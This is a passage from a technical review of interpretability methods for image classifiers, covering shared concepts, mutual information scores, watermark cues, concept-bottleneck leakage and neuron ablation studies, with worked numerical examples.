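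CLIP has its own associations, which could distort the scores. Choi and Lim checked this by placing 100 cut-out albatrosses on pictures of the ocean and of a forest. The CLIP similarity between the images and the word "albatross" was higher with the ocean background (0.281 versus 0.252 with the forest). But the alignment score for "ocean" remained well below the score for "seabird" on both backgrounds, so the method still classified the ocean as context.

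A context concept counts as a bias concept if its average activation in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all the class's context concepts. This test compares the concept with others in the same class, not with its own activation in other classes. A concept that is fairly common everywhere could pass for many classes, so an analyst looking for shared concepts still needs the lift.

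A concept that is a target for both classes in a pair probably represents a shared part, while one that is context for both suggests a shared setting or something that often appears with both. The type can also differ between the two classes. The water jet, for example, might be a target for fountains and context for fireboats.

However, ConceptScope takes both its latents and its similarity scores from CLIP, not from the classifier that an analyst wants to audit. The results therefore describe the photographs as CLIP represents them, and a classifier trained on the same photographs might have no beach concept.

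Choi and Lim provide indirect evidence about classifiers. They divided the ImageNet validation images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average for the class, and measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias concept was strong, and lowest when both were weak.

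We would expect this pattern if the classifiers used the setting as a cue. But a turtle photographed away from the beach may also be harder to see, perhaps because the water is murky. To audit a specific classifier, an analyst could train the sparse autoencoder on that classifier's activations and replace CLIP's similarity score with the classifier's own probability for the class.

### Watermarks

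Some cues come from how people collected the photographs rather than from the objects or their usual surroundings. ImageNet's "carton" class is associated with watermarks in Chinese characters. *Mark My Words* (2023) explains that networks trained on ImageNet can learn to detect these watermarks and then make mistakes on other images with similar patterns. The problem may also affect ImageNet models that are later trained for a different task.

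Watermarks also occur in other classes. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* counted them in 90 of the 1,300 training images of Granny Smith apples, 53 of which came from the same stock photo agency. When the researchers changed images to make the classifier more likely to label them Granny Smith, text appeared in some of them. The apple and carton classes could therefore share a watermark concept.

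A watermark concept might not rank highly, though. Suppose it is active on 6.9% of Granny Smith images, matching the count above, and on 1% of all other images in a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes. Its lift for Granny Smiths would be almost 7, but its one-versus-rest score would be about 0.0001 bits, which is about 1% of the maximum and well below the strict threshold of 0.00049 bits for 8.2 million comparisons. The changed images suggest that the classifier had learned the association anyway, so a low score does not rule out an artefact that affects the network.

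Watermarks are easier to test than hands or beaches because an analyst can add the same watermark to any photograph. If the concept becomes active on marked pictures of dogs and chairs, it responds to the watermark. The analyst can also test photographs from a different source. If these have no watermarks, the association should disappear. The link between tench and hands would probably remain, because people would still be holding the fish.

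### Objects the label leaves out

ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if the photograph contains several objects. For example, "desk" and "computer keyboard" are separate classes, but many desks have keyboards on them. A concept that detects keyboards perfectly would be active in both classes. The classes would appear to share a feature only because the label for the desk photographs omits the keyboard.

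Choi and Lim found that mannequins often appear in photographs of necklaces. A mannequin concept could connect "necklace" with classes of clothing if mannequins also appear in photographs of clothing.

To check this explanation, annotators can list every object in the images where the concept is active. If the concept becomes rare in photographs of desks once the analyst removes those that also show keyboards, the missing labels explain the connection. If it stays common, the concept may respond to something desks and keyboards share, such as straight edges.

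A dataset with several labels per image avoids some of these false connections, but not those caused by the settings of the photographs. Choi and Lim applied their method to COCO images, using every object mentioned in the captions as a label. They still found cats associated with indoor scenes, dogs with couches and living rooms, and birds with trees and feeders.

### Polysemantic concepts

Unrelated classes may also share a concept because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to different things, such as fish scales in one class and piano keys in the other. This can happen because networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so several features have to share neurons. Choi and Lim found that even some of their sparse autoencoder's latents were active for several unrelated things.

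Two filters removed latents that were never strongly active and latents that were active on too many images, leaving 3,103 of 32,768. Neither filter checks whether the images that activate a latent look alike, so a rare latent with two strong but unrelated meanings could pass both.

A latent's name may also leave out some of what the latent responds to. Choi and Lim gave a language model the five images that most strongly activated each latent and asked for a short description. If all five show fish scales, the description will not mention piano keys, even if the latent also responds to them.

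The head-and-throat latent from *Beyond Interpretability* illustrates the difficulty. Its strongest images show birds with white throats and black eyes. These are some of the species on which it was most often active:

| Species | Images where the latent was active |
|---|---|
| Ringed kingfisher | 18 of 30 |
| White-breasted kingfisher | 12 of 30 |
| Belted kingfisher | 9 of 30 |
| Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 7 of 30 |
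| Laysan albatross | 4 of 30 |
| Pelagic cormorant | 4 of 30 |
| Boat-tailed grackle | 3 of 30 |

A shared head-and-throat pattern fits the flycatcher and the albatross fairly well. But pelagic cormorants and male boat-tailed grackles are almost entirely black, so the latent must respond to something else in at least some of those photographs. The three most frequent species are all kingfishers, so the latent may also partly represent kingfishers.

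The counts for the less frequent species are also small. An observed rate of 3 in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 26%. Looking at the cormorant and grackle images separately would best resolve the question, because the kingfishers may dominate any selection of the strongest images.

### Effects of the extraction method

How an analyst extracts concepts can also create or hide sharing. Sarkar and colleagues found shared concepts on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 each concept corresponded to a single class. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's classes having few visual attributes in common. The number of concepts may also be a reason. They used 10 concepts for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, but only 100 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If each of those 100 concepts had represented a single class, a classifier using only the concepts could have classified only about a tenth of the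 images correctly. It classified 59.7% correctly, so some sharing was unavoidable.

The training objective also affects which concepts an analyst finds, even with the same photographs and classes. Sarkar and colleagues required their concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. When they removed this requirement on CIFAR-10, the network became slightly more accurate, but the images that activated each concept no longer had anything obvious in common.

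Sparse autoencoders can hide sharing by splitting a feature across several latents, which *Beyond Interpretability* calls feature absorption. Suppose one latent represents hands in general and another represents a hand holding a fish. If only the more specific latent is active on the tench photographs, the general one will appear to have no connection with fish. Concept bottleneck models can have a different problem, called leakage, in which a concept's activations contain class information outside its stated meaning.

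To check whether the extraction method created the shared concept, an analyst can rerun it with different numbers of concepts and random starting points. The analyst can also look for the suspected feature directly. If hands seem to connect fish with instruments, a linear classifier trained on pictures of hands should find a direction in the same layer that appears often in both classes.

### Inspecting one shared concept

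The following hypothetical inspection of the fish-and-instrument concept from the earlier example shows how these checks work together. The concept is active on 80 of 100 fish images, 80 of 100 instrument images, and 5 of 100 images in each of the other eight classes.

The analyst first looks at the 20 fish images and the 20 instrument images with the strongest activations, because a single list for the whole dataset might contain only fish. A random sample of the other active images is also useful, because the top images may be unusual. Suppose people are holding most of the fish and playing most of the instruments.

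Next, the analyst crops the part of each image where the concept is most active. If the crops show mainly fingers, the concept may respond to fingers, but the cue could also lie outside the crop, because each position in a deep layer can depend on a large area of the image. As Yeh and colleagues note, one position in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 covers a 164-pixel-wide square of a 224-pixel-wide image, more than half of the picture. The analyst should therefore cover the cropped region and confirm that the activation falls. If a concept has no activation map, the analyst can locate its cue the same way, by covering one part of the image at a time.

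The third step is to sort the crops into groups of similar images. It is best to use a different image encoder for this, because the network under study might place two unrelated cues close together. With 80 crops from each class and two clusters, the results might look like one of these:

| | One shared cue: fish crops | One shared cue: instrument crops | Two separate cues: fish crops | Two separate cues: instrument crops |
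|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 72 | 68 | 77 | 3 |
| Cluster 2 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 77 |

In the first case, the mutual information between cluster and class is 0.004 bits, about what chance would produce with 160 crops. Both classes contribute the same kind of crop, which suggests a single cue. In the second case it is 0.77 bits, so the crops from the two classes look different and the concept may be polysemantic.

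Clustering can also separate crops for unimportant reasons. With enough clusters, hands on wet fish and hands on violin strings will fall into different ones. The analyst should try several cluster counts and look at the crops before concluding that the concept has two meanings.

Finally, the analyst marks which images contain hands and counts again. Suppose 80 of the fish images and 80 of the instrument images show hands, and no images in the other classes do. The table gives two possible results with the same activation frequencies by class, so their scores in the original table would be identical.

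| | Images | Active images if the concept detects hands | Active images if it detects something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with hands | 80 | 79 | 64 |
| Fish without hands | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Instruments with hands | 80 | 79 | 64 |
| Instruments without hands | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Other classes, without hands | 800 | 40 | 40 |

If the concept detects hands, it is active on 5% each of the fish without hands, the instruments without hands and everything else. Among these 840 images, the lift for fish is 1 and the mutual information is zero, so hands explain the whole connection. If the concept detects something else, it is still active on 80% of the fish and instruments without hands, and the analyst has to look for another cue.

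Conditional mutual information is a less reliable guide than the frequencies to whether the concept detects hands. If it does, the concept's information about the class falls from 0.348 bits to zero once we know whether an image contains hands. But the information also falls, to 0.096 bits, if the concept ignores hands, because the presence of hands already narrows the class down to fish or instruments.

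Twenty images without hands are enough to distinguish an activation rate of 5% from one of 80%, but not to rule out a smaller second cue. If the concept is active on 1 of 20 images, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 24%. To narrow that range, the analyst would need more photographs of fish without hands. Those photographs may differ in other ways, for example if most were taken underwater, so it would also help to edit the hands out of the original images and measure the activations again. Editing can leave visible traces, but they are unlikely to match the differences between the two sets of photographs.

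To complete the test, the analyst shows the network pictures of hands without fish or instruments. If the concept is active on people typing or waving, hands are enough to activate it. The analyst can then name the concept with some confidence, but needs ablation, which removes the concept from the network's computation, to find out whether the network uses it to recognise fish.

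## Experiments in which the features are known

ImageNet has no record of which photographs contain hands, watermarks or stripes, so it is hard to check what a concept detects. Some researchers instead generate their own images or use photographs with detailed annotations. They then know which features each image contains, and sometimes which ones the network needed, so they can check whether an analyst would reach the right conclusion.

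### Features the network did not need

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of single objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours that varied independently. They trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50 to classify one feature, such as shape, then tested whether a linear classifier could identify all three features from the upper layers. With seven classes per feature, chance accuracy was 14.3%.

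Training generally made the required feature easier to read and the other two harder, but both of those could still be read with above-chance accuracy. A network trained only on shape therefore still had some information about colour. In these pictures, a colour concept would score close to zero because colour is unrelated to the class. In ordinary photographs, colour and class are often related, so a high score doesn't show that the network needed the concept. A leftover colour concept could connect strawberries with fire engines even if the network recognised both by shape.

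Some of this information is present before training. Colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. In a second dataset, each picture showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. A linear classifier could identify either letter, out of 23 possible letters, more than 60% of the time from the same untrained layer. By Fano's inequality, the layer carried at least 1.8 bits about each letter, out of a maximum of 4.5. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the feature. An analyst can score an untrained network of the same design to measure how much information its structure preserves without learning.

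Hermann and Lampinen also made pictures in which two features each predicted the class perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some AlexNet layers, shape was harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted every label. On these pictures, a perfect shape detector and a perfect colour detector each have 2.81 bits of mutual information with the class, the full entropy of seven equally likely classes. Telling which feature the network represents better requires pictures in which colour and shape vary separately.

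A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a more informative one. In a small network with binary inputs instead of images, an easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and a harder one 90% of the time, but the network relied mostly on the easy one. With equally common labels, the easy feature carries 0.278 bits about the label and the harder one 0.531, so ranking them by mutual information would reverse the order of how much the network relied on them.

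### Strong and weak representations

A network can also represent two features very unequally when it needs both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features through separate outputs. Accuracy on new data was above 95% for nearly every feature, so the networks had learned them about equally well. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations each feature explained:

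variance explained = 1 − (squared error when predicting activations from the feature) / (total squared variation)

In one small network, the easy feature was the value of a single input and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The network output both with perfect accuracy, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature, so an analyst could conclude that the network did not compute the hard one.

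To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along each feature's direction. They could flip the network's answer for one feature without changing its answer for the other, unless the move was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller move, so that feature's weaker representation did not make it less important to the output.

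Mutual information partly avoids this problem because rescaling a concept's activations doesn't change its score. But a concept only gets a score if it is in the table. A sparse autoencoder can usually reduce its reconstruction error more by representing features that explain a lot of variance, so it might leave out a weak feature that the network depends on. Failing to find a shared concept in the table is therefore poor evidence that two classes have no feature in common.

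### A caption as a planted cue

Kim and colleagues also tested a cue that, unlike the features in the pictures of shapes, was not part of the object. They wrote a caption on each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the correct class, while in others a random word such as "rabbit" replaced some of the captions. They trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions.

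Testing each network on photographs without captions showed what it had learned to use. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object itself. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, whether they relied more on the image or the caption varied, and accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable.

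Mutual information would not have shown this difference. Suppose the three classes are equally common and every caption is correct. A concept that detects the word "cab" then has a one-versus-rest score of 0.918 bits for cabs, and one that detects "cucumber" has the same score for cucumbers. Captions mattered less for cabs, but both scores are the maximum possible because they measure only how reliable the captions are.

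Kim and colleagues compared these results with their own measure, the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept's direction raises the logit for that class. They trained one direction on images of each class and another on captions, with the remaining pixels shuffled. They repeated the calculation with different random images, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ consistently from 0.5. The TCAV scores closely matched the results without captions. For cucumbers, for example, the score for the image concept rose with the noise level.

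The experiment also tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Fifty people used the maps to rate the importance of the image and the caption. They got the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Looking at highlighted regions is therefore a weak check on whether a network uses a shared concept.

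Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify photographs without the caption, which only approximately answers whether it uses the caption when one is present. A network that can use either cue may still classify photographs correctly after the caption is removed, even though the caption influenced its original predictions.

### How a wing concept can encode the species

Captions are visible, so an analyst who looks at the images will notice them. Leakage is harder to see because the extra information is in the exact value of a concept's activation. Suppose a concept bottleneck model learns a concept for spotted wings from photographs of four equally common bird species:

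| Species | Spotted wings | Concept activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.85 |
| C | No | 0.15 |
| D | No | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept prediction is correct on every photograph. The annotation "spotted wings" provides 1 bit about the species, because it narrows four species down to two. But the activation identifies the species exactly, which takes 2 bits. The second bit is encoded in the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 and between 0.15 and 0.05. Joint training encourages this encoding because the extra bit helps the final classifier and barely affects the concept's accuracy.

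The leaked information can be unrelated to the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team's name helps predict that the person in a photograph is male.

An analyst who counts the spotted-wing concept as on or off would get the correct score of 1 bit but miss the leak, even though the final classifier still receives the full activation. An estimate without a cut-off would give 2 bits and make the concept look unusually informative about species. Neither score would justify saying that the model distinguishes the species by their spots.

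### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two leakage scores. Let A be the true annotation of a concept, C its activation in the model and Y the class label. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information about the class, as a share of the class entropy:

concepts-task leakage = I(C; Y) / H(Y) − I(A; Y) / H(Y)

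In the bird example, this is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. The other score, interconcept leakage, measures extra information about a second concept:

interconcept leakage = | I(C₁; C₂) / √(H(C₁) H(C₂)) − I(A₁; A₂) / √(H(A₁) H(A₂)) |

Suppose species A and C have long bills and the others have short ones. Spots and bill length are then unrelated, so the second term is zero. But the spotted-wing activation identifies the species, so it also determines the bill length. If the bill concept has no leakage, the score is 1 / √(2 × 1), or 0.71. For a whole model, both scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

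Parisini and colleagues tested the leakage scores on synthetic data. Two models classified pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted every concept and every class correctly. They differed only in that one was trained with ten times as much weight on concept errors. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with the larger weight scored 0 and the other 0.674, on a scale where lower is better. Both leakage scores were also higher for the model with the smaller weight, even though the two models were equally accurate.

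Across six synthetic datasets, the correlation with this intervention score ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.24 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. Giving concept errors more weight reduced leakage up to a point, but leakage never reached zero in models that pass on continuous activations. It increased in all nine comparisons when the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, because the models stored the missing information in the remaining ones. It also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the final classifier was too simple for the task.

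Passing on only a yes or no for each concept removes the hidden second bit in the bird example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on information. It can't remove everything, though. If the concept always misses the spots on species B, its errors reveal the species. The on-or-off concept then carries 0.81 bits about the species, less than the annotation's 1 bit, so subtracting gives a negative number. The measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) does detect this leak, because it asks what the activations add once the annotations are known:

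leakage = I(Y; C | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | C, A)

Here it is 0.5 bits. Knowing the annotation leaves two species, and the concept's mistakes separate them in half of the photographs.

A leakage score near zero can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concepts, and 0.002 for the fourth. But the fourth design predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not improve its class predictions. The comparison used a single training run per design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

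Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that annotations are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the annotated concepts will be inaccurate. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if no one has annotated scales. He proposes training models to predict well both from their own concepts and after a person has corrected all of them, and argues that some leakage is then harmless. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but the names of their concepts can still be misleading. If the "spotted wing" concept also encodes the species, its score doesn't measure only whether the wing is spotted.

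### Leakage on bird photographs

The effect can be large on real photographs. One experiment used the same 200 bird species as Koh and colleagues, but kept the original annotations of 109 attributes instead of replacing them with a majority vote for each species. Jointly trained models identified the species about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for sequentially trained ones. When human labels replaced the predicted concepts, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and 30% for the sequential ones, while independently trained models reached about 50%.

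The joint models' advantage therefore came mostly from information that was not in the human labels. Part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred simply because the final classifier was trained on predicted values, which look different from human labels. The sequential models also lost accuracy, even though their concepts were not trained using the species. But the joint models lost about 55 percentage points and the sequential ones only 10, so this mismatch alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

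The extra information was mostly in low-entropy concepts, such as attributes that annotators hardly ever marked. The predictions for these concepts differed most from those of the sequential models, although the strength of this pattern varied between runs. This suggests checking each concept against its entropy limit. An attribute that people marked on 1% of photographs can provide at most 0.081 bits about the species. If the concept's activation scores higher than that by more than estimation error could explain, the concept must be leaking.

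Estimation error matters here because the dataset has only 11,788 photographs. With 200 species, the bias formula for the plug-in estimate gives a bias of about 0.012 bits for an on-or-off annotation and 0.037 bits for an activation in four bins. Subtracting the annotation's estimate from the activation's would therefore show about 0.024 bits of leakage even if there were none. Using the same number of bins for both, or subtracting from each the average estimate obtained with shuffled class labels, would reduce this error.

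Repeating the training does not rule out leakage. When two joint models started from the same network pre-trained on ImageNet, the final classifier of one worked well with the concepts of the other, so both had encoded the extra information in similar ways. Models trained from scratch did not share their encoding. A concept with the same high score in several training runs may therefore be leaking in all of them, particularly if the runs share a starting point.

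### The same network on different photographs

The images chosen for the analysis affect the results even when the network stays the same. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained a single scene classifier using two sets of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the concepts that best predicted the class "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks. With Pascal, they were playthings and roads.

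Of 123 individual neurons, 60 also received very different names depending on which dataset was used. One was labeled a pool-table neuron with ADE20k and a horse neuron with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained directions for 32 concepts on each dataset. The directions detected their concepts well, but the two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

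How often a feature appears in the images also limits its score. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k photographs. A neuron that detects dogs perfectly can therefore have a multi-class score of at most 0.53 bits on Pascal and 0.045 bits on ADE20k. It could rank near the top on one dataset and far down on the other, so its rank depends on the images as well as the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. It would also help if a table of shared concepts reported how often each concept is active in the chosen images.

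Ramaswamy and colleagues found another reason to doubt explanations based on named concepts. When they trained linear classifiers on a standard network's features, concepts were usually harder to learn than classes, although people tend to assume that a network detects a bed first and then concludes that the room is a bedroom. On a precision measure adjusted for how common each category is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. All five of the main concepts in one explanation of "bathroom", including toilets and bathtubs, were harder to detect than bathrooms. A high score between "toilet" and "bathroom" could therefore arise because the network recognises bathrooms and infers the toilet.

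### Concepts that always appear together

A model can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept because the annotations are correlated. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph, and their model still confidently predicted the bill's shape, length and colour. It still did so for two of these concepts after they removed the whole head. The model had probably learned to infer the bill from the rest of the bird.

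To control the correlation, the researchers generated scenes containing six kinds of three-dimensional shape. One pair was the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They varied how often the two appeared together in training, then tested the models on scenes where the shapes appeared independently. Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations with less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 43.1% for the icosphere and 99.5% for the torus. The models had learned the torus, which was easier, and used it to predict the icosphere.

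Mutual information doesn't prevent this mistake. Suppose icospheres and tori each appear in half of the scenes, their correlation is 0.89, and the "icosphere" concept perfectly detects tori instead. Since 94.5% of scenes contain both shapes or neither, the concept carries 0.69 bits about whether there is an icosphere. On scenes where the shapes are independent, it carries none. A high score on correlated images therefore doesn't confirm that the concept is named correctly, and two classes that seem to share icospheres might share tori instead.

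Heidemann and colleagues suggest testing each concept separately on images that contain only one of the two features. This test revealed the problem with the icosphere, which accuracy on the ordinary test images had not. They also gave these images more weight in training, which raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94 but did not solve the problem. Neither method works if the features always appear together, as the octagonal shape and the word "stop" do on German traffic signs.

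### Small experiments and large networks

One counterexample is enough to show that an inference can fail, and these experiments provide several. They do not show how often it fails in a large network, because the synthetic datasets have only a few features and the researchers chose how those features were related. Photographs contain far more features, many of them correlated in ways nobody has recorded.

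A slightly different task can even reverse an effect. When Lampinen and colleagues used pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour. When they put three objects in each picture and reduced the categories to two, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Neither result is a safe guide to which features dominate in a network trained on millions of photographs.

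The bird experiments use real photographs, but only about 59 per species, and every class is a bird. They can show that a wing concept encodes the species, but not how often leakage connects classes as different as fish and instruments. Leakage in the strict sense is also defined only for a concept with a stated meaning, so the scores of Parisini and colleagues do not apply to an unnamed sparse autoencoder latent.

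The caption experiment is the easiest to repeat on a larger scale. An analyst could add the same small mark to some photographs in two unrelated classes, continue training a large network on them, and check whether the mark appears in the table as a shared concept. Testing the network on unmarked photographs would show whether it had come to depend on the mark. If the mark did appear in the table, that would show the method can find a cue of that kind, though a small, identical mark is probably easier to find than a hand or a tower.

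## Removing concepts to see whether the network uses them

Suppose a small network has two neurons, A and B, that are exact copies of each other. In the zebra-and-horse example, both output 1 on the 50 images with active stripes and 0 on the other 50. The horse logit is always 0, and the zebra logit is

zebra logit = 4A + 0B − 2

The network classifies an image as a zebra whenever A is active, and it is right 80% of the time. A and B always have the same value, so each has 0.278 bits of mutual information with the class label and 1 bit with the predicted class. But setting A to zero makes the network classify every image as a horse, while setting B to zero changes nothing.

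Setting a concept to zero is the simplest form of ablation. It finds the difference between A and B that mutual information misses, but it can mislead as well. Suppose another network uses the larger of the two activations:

zebra logit = 4 × max(A, B) − 2

This network makes the same predictions as the first, but ablating either neuron has no effect because the other one still supplies the value.

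| Ablated | Accuracy if the output reads only A | Accuracy if the output reads the larger of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| A | 50% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% |

An analyst who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that the second network uses neither.

### Do scores predict the damage?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a neuron's relationship with the classes predicts how much removing it hurts the network's performance. They used three networks: a fully connected one with two hidden layers for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set the output of one neuron or one whole filter to zero on every image, without changing the weights, and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

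They then calculated the rank correlation between class selectivity and damage, which would be 1 if removing more selective neurons always did more damage and −1 if it always did less. On MNIST it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

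Selectivity gives shared concepts low scores, so it might be the wrong measure. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information. The results were slightly less consistent, with some sign of a relationship between mutual information and damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but mutual information was still generally a poor predictor.

Batch normalisation lowered the filters' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class. It also made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust when the researchers removed many filters in succession. A network whose filters each carry information about several classes can therefore depend less on any one filter.

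Amjad and colleagues found that mutual information poorly predicted the effect of removing neurons partly because neurons in different layers were being compared. They ranked neurons by mutual information and removed them cumulatively, starting from either end of the ranking. Across a whole digit-recognition network, removing the lowest-scoring neurons did more harm than removing neurons at random. But within a single layer of a ReLU network, removing the highest-scoring neurons usually did the most harm.

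Four made-up neurons show how both results can be true:

| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost when removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.05 | 4 |
| 2 | First | 0.10 | 6 |
| 3 | Second | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4 | Second | 0.40 | 2 |

In each layer, the neuron with the higher score matters more. But across all four neurons, the rank correlation between score and importance is −0.6, because the second-layer neurons have high scores but are easy to replace. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

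The finding makes a ranking within one layer somewhat useful for deciding what to ablate first. However, it was weaker in networks with sigmoid neurons or batch normalisation, and all the networks were small and fully connected. It also concerns the average effect of removing many neurons, so it does not justify the inference for a single concept. Neurons A and B, for example, are in the same layer and have the same score.

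### Damage to particular classes

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the damage from removing a concept that matters to only a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring accuracy class by class. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then removed single filters.

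One AlexNet filter responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally large classes lowers the average by 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in the overall figure. For more than half of the filters in the same layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

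Some filters mattered to classes with little in common. Zhou and colleagues describe an ImageNet filter that responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it hurt classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles most. This is good evidence that the network used one feature for unrelated classes, although the name "trade signs" comes only from looking at the images that activated the filter most.

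The largest drop among hundreds of classes will be partly due to chance. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions by rotating the layer's activations, setting one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotating the result back. They took the largest drop over all classes for these directions too, so chance inflates both sets of results. The filters still caused larger drops than the random directions, which suggests that individual filters do specialise.

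Selectivity was a better guide to this kind of damage, as more selective filters tended to cause a larger drop in their worst-affected class even though they did less harm overall. Predicting which class would be most affected was harder. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to do this from a filter's selectivity, its correlation with each predicted class, or its match with named visual categories. On filters from networks the classifiers had not seen, each was right about 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes. Some of the pairs in a table of shared concepts will probably fail in the same way.

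Removing several filters had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever filter most reduced accuracy for a chosen class. Accuracy for that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five filters were removed and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random filters had a negligible effect. Each class therefore depended on a small group of filters, and no single ablation would have revealed the whole group.

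### Training without selective neurons

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) raises two objections to removing single neurons. One is redundancy. The other is that the network was trained with the neuron present, so removing it shows how the trained network behaves without it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron.

To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. They added class selectivity to the loss:

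loss = cross-entropy − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective filters, and a positive α rewards them. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to about its original level when a stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, and it fell below that level under still stronger penalties. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful, and the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25% with α at 5.

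The penalty applied only to single filters, so the networks might have kept their selectivity by moving it to combinations of filters. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Most of the selectivity was therefore gone, but those two layers may have kept some of it in combinations.

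These results are a reason not to discard shared concepts in favour of selective ones. They do not show that networks can do without concepts that carry class information, because a concept shared by several classes can have low selectivity but high mutual information. Penalising selectivity might even push a network towards such concepts. Retraining also cannot show whether a particular existing network uses a particular concept, because it produces a different network.

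For an existing network, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a more specific prediction. If individual neurons that respond to curves are necessary, removing them should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the most selective neurons should do the most damage. If the network relies on a combination of neurons instead, removing the curve direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron. For a direction v with length 1 and a vector of activations x, the analyst removes it by computing

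x′ = x − (x · v) v

where x · v is the concept activation. This leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

### Removing sparse autoencoder latents

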